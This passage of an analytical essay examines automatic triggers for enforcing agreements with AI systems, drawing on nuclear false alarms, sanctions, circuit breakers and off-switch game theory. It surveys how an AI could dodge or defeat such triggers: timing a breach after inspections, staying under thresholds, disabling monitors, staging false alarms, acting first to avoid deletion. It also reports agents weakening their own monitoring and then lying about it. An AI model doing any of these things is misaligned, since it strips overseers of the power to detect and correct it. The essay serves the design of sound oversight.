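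Under monthly inspections, a breach might go undetected for up to 30 days. If it started on a random day, the chance of an inspection within seven days would be about 23%, but an AI that knew the schedule would start just after an inspection and reduce that chance to zero. If inspectors instead came unannounced, with a one in 30 chance each day, the chance of catching the breach within seven days would be about 21% whenever it started. By the earlier formula, the penalty would then have to be nearly four times the gain to deter a breach, even if the response to an inspection were instant.

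Automation can therefore remove nearly all of the decision delay, some of the execution delay if software can carry out the response, and the wait for attribution if the response is a protective suspension. That leaves detection, which was by far the longest delay in the Hugging Face case. Where detection alone takes longer than the breakout time, spending on better monitors will help more than speeding up the automatic response. If an AI could finish a breach within minutes, even good monitors might be too slow, and the developer would have to prevent the breach instead.

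## How often would an automatic response fire by mistake?

A monitor that checks an AI daily instead of monthly finds a breach sooner but has about 30 times as many chances to be wrong. If the response follows within seconds, nobody has time to notice the mistake first. The number of false triggers depends mostly on the monitor's accuracy, but the share of triggers that are false also depends on how rare breaches are.

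### Rare breaches

Suppose a meter checks once a day whether an AI has kept to its computing limit. The meter detects 99% of breaches and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the days when the AI complies. If the AI breaks the limit on one day in 1,000, then over 1,000 days the meter will probably detect the one breach and give about one false alarm. There would be about 0.37 false triggers a year, and only about half of all triggers would be real.

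| Breaches | False triggers a year | Real triggers a year | Share of triggers that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day in 1,000 | 0.365 | 0.361 | 50% |
| One day in 10,000 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 9% |
| One day in 100,000 | 0.365 | 0.004 | 1% |

If the agreement deters breaches well, breaches will be rare, so most triggers will be false alarms. Staff who see ten false alarms for every real one may learn to ignore them all, whereas an automatic response would fire each time.

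More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A meter that takes a reading every ten minutes takes 52,560 a year, and if 0.1% of them are wrong, it gives a false alarm about once a week. The developer could filter out momentary glitches by requiring several high readings in a row. But this would use up some of the breakout time, and a meter stuck on a high reading would still cause a false alarm.

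### Letting sensors vote

Chemical plants and power stations often use three sensors and shut down only if at least two of them detect a danger. One faulty sensor therefore cannot shut down the plant by itself or prevent a necessary shutdown. The earlier example of three trustees with computing licences follows the same rule.

Take three meters that each give a false alarm on 1% of checks and detect 95% of breaches. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two give a false alarm together is

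3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

and the chance that at least two detect a breach is

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3%

Three mediocre meters therefore do better on both counts than the single good meter above. But suppose a fault makes all three give a false alarm at once on 0.1% of checks. The cause could be a bad software update, a power surge, or a mistake in the meters' shared definition of the AI's computing.

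| Alarms needed | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms with the shared fault | Breaches detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3.0% | 3.1% | 99.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.13% | 99.3% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 86% |

With daily checks, the shared fault raises the rate of false triggers under two-of-three voting from one every nine years to about one every two years, and causes more than three quarters of them. Making each meter ten times less prone to its own false alarms would only reduce the chance of a false trigger on each check from 0.13% to 0.10%. Requiring all three meters to agree would reduce it by about the same amount, but would miss one breach in seven.

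Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often model it by assuming that a fixed share of each sensor's faults affects all the sensors at once, and even a share of a tenth, as here, outweighs all other sources of error. Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation because the same people tend to buy three similar sensors, install them in the same place and update them on the same day. A developer could make shared faults less likely by combining different kinds of evidence, such as a data centre's electricity use, its network traffic and the signed receipts from its chips, but would have to consider separately the possibility of an AI tampering with all three.

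### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American missile warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket's engine and radars on the ground to track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of response. Duty officers examined a possible launch in a missile display conference. If it might be a threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The president would join only at the last level, a missile attack conference.

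In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences from October 1979 to June 1980. By then, no one had ever called a missile attack conference.

The first of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, got a call about it at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to be left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

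On 9 November a much larger attack appeared on the screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, with more than 200 missiles from submarines alone. A test scenario had entered the live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memorandum to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Other command posts received data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, so officers there noticed the discrepancy within 60 seconds. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes.

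By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes a more alarming account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary. In his version, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

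Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. Brown had assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning. The next false alarms had other causes. In March 1980 NORAD detected real missiles but could not immediately tell whether one of them was heading for Alaska, Canada, the tip of Oregon or somewhere else. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union.

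At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning was false. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the command posts by sending a message that listed zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had begun changing some of the zeros to 2s.

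Officers concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, different command posts received different numbers, and the supposed launches followed no logical pattern. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was still following the procedure for a threat assessment conference. Three days later, NORAD recreated the fault to find its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

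The satellites and radars were independent, but the chip was in equipment that passed on their combined results. Voting among sensors does not protect against a fault that comes after the vote. Officers discovered the mistake because some data reached them by another route. Before this incident, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack. Afterwards, he usually had to first compare NORAD's data with the data received directly. Another document from the National Security Archive says that NORAD also switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. An agreement with an AI would need similar precautions for the program that counts the meters' votes and cuts off the computing.

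Hart and Goldwater said the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, since only people could order a launch. But GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. People corrected every mistake, but each time they needed evidence that the faulty equipment had not affected and a few minutes to check it.

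### Five launches and one cause

A Soviet officer had less evidence shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a satellite signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then another, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. It was close to the equinox, when the sun, the base and the satellite could line up.

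Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalls in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". He reported a malfunction. Radar operators had told him they saw no missiles, and he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also found it suspicious that the alarm had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so easily. He became certain the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded, and has since put the odds that it was false at 50-50.

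As the reports accumulated, the computer changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". But all five reports came from one satellite looking at the same sunlit clouds, so the later ones added little evidence. The many levels of checks probably added little for the same reason. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American bases from a different angle, so that at least one would always be free of reflections.

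Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer, and the radar operators were only a support service. A rule that required both satellite and radar evidence would have given the right answer without him. A report from him might not have led to war, because the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

### Estimates of the rate

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) used American records from 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 display conferences about possible threats each year, with an average of 143. Threat assessment conferences, the second level, happened either twice a year or not at all, so fewer than one alarm in 150 reached that level.

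Barrett and colleagues then modelled how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a mistaken warning. Their median estimate was 0.9% a year and their mean was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The range is more informative than the median or mean because there was no data on how likely leaders would be to launch after a serious false warning during a crisis. No country had ever received one, so the model treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

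About half of the mean risk comes from crises, although the model's assumptions imply less than one day of crisis a year on average. One reason is that the voting rule becomes weaker in a crisis. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who says NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two of them indicated one. During a crisis, intelligence would already indicate an attack, so one false alarm from a sensor could be enough. NORAD might also have counted an unexplained sensor failure as evidence of attack.

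In the three-meter example, this would be like having one meter stuck on "breach". An alarm from either of the others would then trigger the response, raising the rate of mistaken responses from 0.03% to 2%. An agreement with an AI would have the same weakness if the developer's general suspicion of the AI counted as one of the votes, because the developer would be most likely to respond by mistake when it was already suspicious.

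More time to check would reduce the risk. In the model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because missiles would take longer to arrive. By analogy, if a developer made a breach slower to complete, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the data centre, it could use a trigger that waits for better evidence.

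### Punishing the innocent

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a trigger was false. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price may fall because somebody has cheated or because customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

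In the model, no firm ever cheats, and each can work out that the others haven't either, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still fight these price wars because, if they excused every low price, each could cheat and blame weak demand. The threatened price war must cost a firm enough that the added risk of starting one cancels the extra profit from producing a little more.

If the firms could detect cheating perfectly, they could threaten permanent competition and never have to carry it out, because no firm would cheat. With an imperfect signal, a false alarm would sooner or later trigger the permanent penalty and end the cartel, even if every firm had kept its word.

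The same reasoning applies to an AI that gets 20 from every month of cooperation and nothing during a month of penalty. A small breach would earn it an extra 30. A breach sets off the trigger 90% of the time, and each month of compliance has a 1% chance of setting it off by mistake. Breaching therefore raises the chance of a penalty by 89 percentage points.

| Length of penalty | Average cost of a breach to the AI | Does it deter? | Time a compliant AI spends under penalty |
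|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 18 | No | 1% |
| Two months | 35 | Yes | 2% |
| Twelve months | 191 | Yes | 11% |
| Permanent | 1,780 | Yes | 42% of the first ten years, and eventually all |

(A month of penalty costs the AI slightly less than 20, because false triggers would have spoiled some of those months anyway.)

A two-month penalty is enough to deter this breach. A permanent penalty would also deter it, but would carry a 70% chance of a false trigger ending the agreement within ten years, and the humans would then lose the AI's work as well. A larger gain requires a longer penalty, and a breach worth 300 would require 21 months. Even a permanent penalty could not deter a breach worth more than 1,780, so the developer would have to prevent such a breach or threaten something worse than the end of cooperation.

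False triggers also weaken deterrence. If they happened in 10% of months, the AI would lose only 160 on average from a permanent penalty, because the agreement would probably not last long even if the AI complied.

A compliant AI can spend less time under penalty when each penalty is longer, if the developer also requires stronger evidence to trigger one. Suppose that requirement lowers false triggers to 0.1% a month but also lowers the chance of catching a breach to 60%. The penalty then has to last three months instead of two, but a compliant AI would spend only 0.3% of its time under penalty, compared with 2% before.

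The firms in Green and Porter's model never find out why the price fell, but a developer can often inspect the meter afterwards. If the developer finds a broken part, it can cancel the penalty and compensate the AI without weakening deterrence, provided that an AI in breach couldn't have produced the same evidence. The developer then needs a penalty that might fall on an innocent AI only when the cause is still in doubt.

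### China's circuit breaker

A trigger can also help cause the event it is meant to guard against. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

The index fell through both levels on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it fell 5% less than 15 minutes after the markets opened. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within about two minutes. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days, and concluded that it had done more harm than good.

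The usual explanation is a magnet effect. As the fall in prices approached 5%, investors who feared that a halt would trap them hurried to sell, and their selling triggered the halt. The two levels were so close together that investors mainly took the pause as a warning that they had little time left to sell.

Investors also had other reasons to sell, including weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Prices rose the day after the regulator dropped the rule, but by then it had also announced new limits on those sales. The circuit breaker probably made the falls faster, though it's hard to say by how much.

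An AI could behave like those investors. If it is close to a limit and expects to lose unfinished work in a suspension, it has a reason to use more computing power to finish early, which could take it over the limit. Keeping the work intact during a suspension, as the rules on suspended treaties suggest, would weaken that reason. The developer could also leave a wide gap between the level that causes a brief pause and the level that causes a long one.

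### Acting first

The investors had broken no rule. They sold because they feared a halt. Similarly, an AI that was content with an agreement might break it because it feared the automatic response would fire by mistake.

Suppose an AI wants above all to survive the next ten years, and the agreement says that any trigger leads to its permanent deletion. With a 1% chance of a false trigger each month, it has only a 30% chance of surviving if it complies. If it thinks its chance of escaping or disabling the mechanism is higher than that, it does better to try. Cutting false triggers to 0.1% a month would raise its chance of surviving through compliance to 89%. If a trigger led only to a two-month suspension, the AI would survive it and would not have this reason to act first.

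States can reason in the same way. Schelling described how two countries that both prefer peace may each consider attacking first, because each fears that the other is about to. From 1981, the KGB's main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). By autumn 1983, some senior Soviet officials feared that NATO would use its exercises as cover for an attack. Petrov's alarm came at about this time, so his superiors may have been unusually ready to believe it.

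The alarms of June 1980 revived Kahn's worry that one side's precautions would alarm the other. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether the American alert might set off a chain reaction if Soviet officers responded to it. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Although the two countries had separate warning systems, such a response would have meant that their errors were no longer independent.

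The same calculation would apply to an AI that watched its developer for signs of betrayal. If the AI's judgement were as accurate as the first meter, and the developer planned to betray it on one day in 10,000, then ten of every 11 alarms would be false. Where the agreement explains what a suspension means, the developer should therefore also state how often the AI should expect false triggers. If the AI knew that a faulty meter was likely to suspend it about once every two years, it could reasonably wait out the first suspension, but a third in the same month would be harder to attribute to a fault.

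## How could the trigger be avoided, disabled or set off on purpose?

An AI that wants to break an agreement can choose when and how to do so. It could stay just below the threshold, hide the evidence, or disable whatever carries out the response. It could make the response too damaging for humans to allow, or influence the people who decide what counts as a breach. The AI or an outsider could also stage a false breach to harm a rival or discredit the mechanism. Governments, companies and investors have already shown how all six can happen. Applying their experience to an AI is an analogy, but a rule's weak points tend to be the same whoever tries to exploit them.

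### Below the threshold and out of sight

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. One criterion was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second. A month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The US government took a year to replace the criterion. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that any definition of an AI chip will need repeated revision as chips change.

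A limit on computing has a similar weakness, because somebody can split a large project into parts that each stay below it. Scher and Thiergart compare one data centre of 100,000 chips with 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Even if splitting the work cost 30% more, a government could afford it, and each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds every year. At that rate, after two years, an AI that had never exceeded its limit could do work that would have taken nine times the limit at the start.

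The usual way to stop people from splitting an amount to stay under a threshold is to add up the parts and forbid such splitting. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to break up a deposit so that the bank doesn't report it. A computer can add up deposits, but someone has to judge why the customer made them, because some small businesses have innocent reasons to deposit slightly less than $10,000. The tax authority seized money from several owners who had earned it legally, and changed its policy only in 2014.

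Volkswagen hid its diesel cars' emissions with software that recognised the pattern of a laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments, and the US government accused the company in September 2015.

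The European Union responded by requiring road tests for new models from 2017. A road test is harder to recognise, but traffic and weather make its results less consistent, so regulators at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The evidence was more representative, but the threshold was looser. A developer that monitored an AI's ordinary work as well as its tests would face a similar trade-off, and would also have to read more of its customers' data. Monitoring may still miss a breach. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December, found that many of the properties that let humans catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

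### Broken machinery and expensive responses

The World Trade Organization once had an unusually automatic system for enforcing its rules. If a panel found a country in breach, the ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The winner could eventually impose tariffs in return. But the loser could appeal first, and any member could block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States objected to how the judges had been ruling and blocked appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing country could then keep a ruling from ever taking effect by appealing it, because there was no one to hear the appeal. Indonesia did this in 2022, after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

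The European Union and several other members set up a substitute appeal procedure, but it binds only the countries that join, and Indonesia had not. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without a final ruling. That power is harder to block, but it lets the EU decide whether its own complaint is justified.

An AI might disable part of the system that detects and responds to breaches without planning to break an agreement. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so. A developer can make disabling the monitor less useful by suspending the AI whenever the monitor's signal is lost, but an ordinary network failure would then suspend the AI too.

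Even if an automatic response works, whoever controls it may be unwilling to let it run. In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Rusal, a company that produced about 6% of the world's aluminium, because the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. The price of aluminium rose by about 30% in two weeks. The Treasury postponed the deadline for cutting ties with Rusal several times, and lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Deripaska gave up control. The sanctions had some effect, but the Treasury did less than it had threatened.

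An AI could become indispensable on purpose, whereas Rusal hadn't grown large in order to deter sanctions. The best protection is to have a substitute ready before it is needed. The hospitals would have to pay for a second system they rarely used, train staff on it, and occasionally switch to it to check that it worked. An older model from the same developer would be a cheap substitute, but it might share the first AI's goals.

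### Friendly auditors and staged breaches

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, even for factories that were well above it. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

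An agreement with an AI could choose its auditors in the same way. Somebody would have to pay for the repeated measurements, and the developer would lose its say over who inspected its systems. The developer would need watching as well as the AI, because it would lose revenue if an auditor found a breach. Random assignment also does not stop either of them from influencing the definition of a breach while the parties are still writing it. (An AI might also try to persuade whoever can override the response, which calls for separate safeguards.)

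Investors have sometimes arranged a breach for profit. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower fails to pay its debts. In 2013 GSO, a credit fund belonging to Blackstone, held such contracts on Codere, a struggling Spanish gambling company. GSO helped refinance Codere on terms that required it to pay some interest two days after the last permitted date. Codere's lenders got their money, but the late payment met the contracts' definition of a failure to pay, so the sellers had to pay GSO.

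In 2019 the industry's trade body offered a new definition, under which a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from or causes a real decline in the borrower's finances. This makes a staged default less profitable. But it also requires a committee to judge whether the borrower's finances have declined, whereas Codere's late payment could be confirmed by checking the date.

A rival developer could profit from a false breach that suspended a competitor's AI, and an opponent of the agreement could use one to make the other side seem dishonest. The AI might set off its own trigger a few times, in ways that looked like faults, until the engineers made the trigger less sensitive. Even a sincere accusation can discredit later ones. In the Yellow Rain affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons. Roberts writes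 that the administration's failure to persuade other governments led many of them to distrust American evidence in general.

Independent meters with signed readings would make a breach harder to fake. Humans could also ensure that nobody who can report a breach gains from the response. They could impose a penalty only after an investigation, though this would delay the penalty.

### Rules, judges and secret thresholds

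Kydland and Prescott preferred rules because officials with discretion tend to be lenient once a breach has happened. But the other side can study a rule beforehand. Nvidia could design a chip to fit the American criterion, and GSO could choose the date of a payment. A judge with discretion could have asked what each rule was for and responded to tricks that nobody foresaw when writing it. Anyone planning to exploit a loophole would then have to guess how the judge would decide.

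Publishing a trigger therefore lets the AI know that it will be penalized for a breach, as deterrence requires, but also how much it can take without being penalized.

Humans can separate these two pieces of information. Suppose the trigger allows an AI to exceed its computing limit by 10%, to make room for errors in the meter. If the AI knows this, it can take almost 10% extra every day, and making the penalty larger will not change that. Now suppose that a program secretly picks a new threshold each day, anywhere from 0 to 20% with equal probability. Each extra percentage point is worth 1 to the AI, and a response cancels the day's gain and imposes a loss *L*. Taking *x* percentage points is then worth, on average,

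*x*(1 − *x*/20) − *Lx*/20

This is highest when *x* is 10 − *L*/2. With a loss of 10, the AI does best to take 5%, and with a loss of 20 or more it does best to take nothing. The average threshold is still 10%, but the AI no longer knows how much it can take without triggering the response.

The random trigger is worse than the fixed one for an honest AI that exceeds the limit by accident. If it went over by 2%, it would set off the random trigger one time in ten, but never the fixed one. The program could instead pick thresholds between 5% and 15%, so that smaller mistakes wouldn't set off the trigger, but a dishonest AI could then safely exceed the limit by 5%.

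Changing the threshold daily would be more effective than keeping one threshold secret, because the AI could find a fixed threshold by taking slightly more each day. Secrecy also lets a developer claim afterwards that the threshold was wherever suited it. To prevent this, the developer could give each day's number to a third party in a sealed file and reveal it later. However, random thresholds don't help against an AI that can read the file. They are of little use against a single decisive breach, because the threshold's level makes no difference to an AI that expects to escape before the response arrives.

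Combining a rule with a judge seems better than using either alone. A fixed or random threshold could trigger a protective suspension, and a judge could penalize conduct that stayed below the threshold but clearly defeated its purpose. The judge would work slowly and might be lenient, but the AI could not be sure of the delay or the leniency.

### When would an AI leave the switch alone?

These precautions would be unnecessary if the AI wanted the mechanism to work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an AI might want this. The game has a human and a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

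Let *U* be the action's value to the human, *π*(*U*) the chance that the human allows it, and E an average over what the robot believes. Being switched off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is the value of waiting minus the value of its better alternative:

Δ = E[*π*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A perfectly rational human stops the action only if it is harmful. Waiting then costs the robot nothing and may prevent a mistake, so an unsure robot prefers to wait. To see how this changes, suppose that the action would either help the human by 10 or harm the human by 10:

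| Robot's confidence that the action helps | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Value of waiting if the human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With a human who never errs, the advantage of waiting falls from 4 to 0.1 as the robot becomes more confident, and disappears when it is certain. With a human who errs 5% of the time, the robot does better to bypass the switch once it is more than 95% confident. It defers only while it expects the human's judgement to be better than its own. Bypassing the switch can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. They also warn against making a robot very unsure, because it would be of little use.

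The robot has a reason to wait only because a human's decision to switch it off is evidence of what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which would stop the robot whether its action was good or bad. An automatic trigger provides more evidence than lightning but less than a human's decision. If most of its alarms are false, even an AI that shared its developer's goals could have a reason to bypass the trigger.

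Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and only then decide. Later work has found more exceptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a criticism by Carey, who showed that a robot with mistaken assumptions about the human can resist shutdown even though its designers made it uncertain. It also cites Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot that understands an imperfect human well can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. With an imperfect human, a robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, but uncertainty may not be enough.

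Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
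|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the AI does better if it sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human, even though both want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

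The game also fits an agreement poorly because the robot has no goals except the human's. An AI that needs the threat of a penalty presumably has some goals of its own, and may be quite sure of them. Its reason to leave the trigger alone has to come mostly from the agreement, for example from knowing that a mistaken suspension will be short and that the developer will compensate the AI for it.

### An AI more capable than the designers

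Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. As an AI becomes more capable, it will be in roughly that position more often, so it may lose its reason to leave the trigger alone at about the time it becomes able to defeat the trigger.

Scher and Thiergart think that many of today's designs for checking agreements would probably fail against such an AI. They cite a security standard in which the most dangerous attack takes roughly 1,000 people several years and up to $1 billion. Few governments could manage that today, but AIs as capable as human experts could attack with the equivalent of 100,000 workers. Special chips take years to replace, so the defenders might not be able to fix a weakness in time. Other AIs could help the defenders, but a misaligned one might sabotage the mechanism it was meant to protect. Scher and Thiergart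 conclude that it is probably futile to try to design a mechanism now that would withstand a superintelligence.

Humans have to block every route, because the AI needs only one. If humans blocked each of the six routes with 95% reliability, and failures were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was open. To reduce this to 5%, they would need more than 99% reliability on each. The AI would have to find the open route, though, and a failed attempt could expose the AI. This risk deters an AI less as it gets better at predicting which attempts will succeed.

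One response is to use simple mechanisms that are hard to cheat. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the cables between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection is fast enough to send out text but too slow for the chips to join a large training run. Inspectors can check a cable without reading any code. However, the limit is crude because it also blocks useful training, and it does not affect chips that inspectors have not found.

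Another option is to make the system stop unless its permission is renewed, as with chip licences that expire. To keep running, an AI would then have to forge a permission or get someone to issue one. Railways have long used the same principle, with brakes that come on unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal. The pedal is meant to show that the driver is in control, but it only detects weight. In January 2003 a driver near Waterfall, in Australia, had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train derailed and seven people died.

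Expiry by default can also make some of the other routes easier. A rival could stop a compliant AI by blocking its renewals, without having to fake a breach. If hospitals depend on the AI, every missed renewal makes the mechanism harder to justify keeping. An AI with a breakout time of a few hours might need its permission renewed every hour, or 8,760 times a year. If one renewal in 1,000 failed by accident, the AI would stop about nine times a year.

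Adding a second, independent way to renew would cut accidental stops to less than one a century if either renewal were enough to keep the AI running. But the AI would then have to forge only one of them. Requiring both would make forgery harder, but would cause roughly twice as many accidental stops as having only one way to renew.

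## Should anyone be able to stop the response?

A mechanism that is harder to defeat usually also stops a compliant AI more often. An override would let somebody correct those mistakes. But anyone who can call off the response to a false alarm from a broken meter can probably also call off the response to a real breach, and an AI that expects this has less reason to comply. Kahn's hypothetical doomsday machine had no override, so a computer error could end the world. Congress let presidents waive the sanctions on India and Pakistan, and by late 2001 presidents had waived all the nuclear-related ones.

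### Bargaining after the breach

Even firm officials may call off a penalty. Once a breach is over, the penalty can no longer prevent it and often hurts both sides, so both may gain by agreeing to cancel it. Economists call this renegotiation.

In the earlier example of a slow response, the AI secures 80 of its 100 before the response takes effect. Suppose the AI then loses 100 from the penalty, and the humans lose 20 because they no longer have the AI's work. If the penalty were always carried out, a breach would be worth −8 to the AI on average, so it would comply. But after a breach, the AI can offer the humans 40 to cancel the penalty. The AI then loses 40 instead of 100, and the humans gain 40 instead of losing 20, so each side is better off by 60. An AI that foresees this bargain can expect 46 from a breach, more than twice what it gets from complying.

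Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the two sides never both want to replace what it prescribes. An agreement can achieve this by letting the injured side profit from the penalty. If the penalty were unpaid work by the AI worth 50 to the humans, they would refuse any offer below 50 to waive it. But they would also profit from a false trigger. The agreement could therefore let an independent inspector cancel the penalty if the meter was broken, and let only the humans who receive the work forgive a real breach.

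Letting people stop the response weakens deterrence mainly when they can consider whether the penalty is still worth carrying out, as well as whether the breach happened.

### The DAO

In 2016 the investors in a fund called The DAO needed an override but had none. The fund was a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger of payments. Investors voted on how to spend the money, and no manager could interfere. The fund's promoters advertised the code as unstoppable. The fund raised more than $150 million in May (Morris 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*). That month a few researchers began writing a call for a moratorium, as one of them recalls in Fortune (2026).

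Three weeks later, on 17 June, an attacker found a way to withdraw the same money repeatedly. Fortune compares the flaw to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. The attacker took more than $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, about a third of the fund.

The attacker could not spend the ether yet. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that it had gone into an offshoot of the fund, whose rules would hold it for at least about 27 days. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, told Bitcoin Magazine that this delay would give people time to decide what to do.

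Buterin wanted a temporary freeze, in effect a protective suspension, to gain more time. A week later developers released software that let miners, who run the computers that update the ledger, vote on it. The freeze would also have blocked investors who had legitimately moved their money into offshoots of their own. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, promised a later update to exempt them. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, then reported a serious flaw in the hastily written freeze that let anyone make the miners' computers run programs for free, which could crowd out legitimate transactions. The developers abandoned the freeze.

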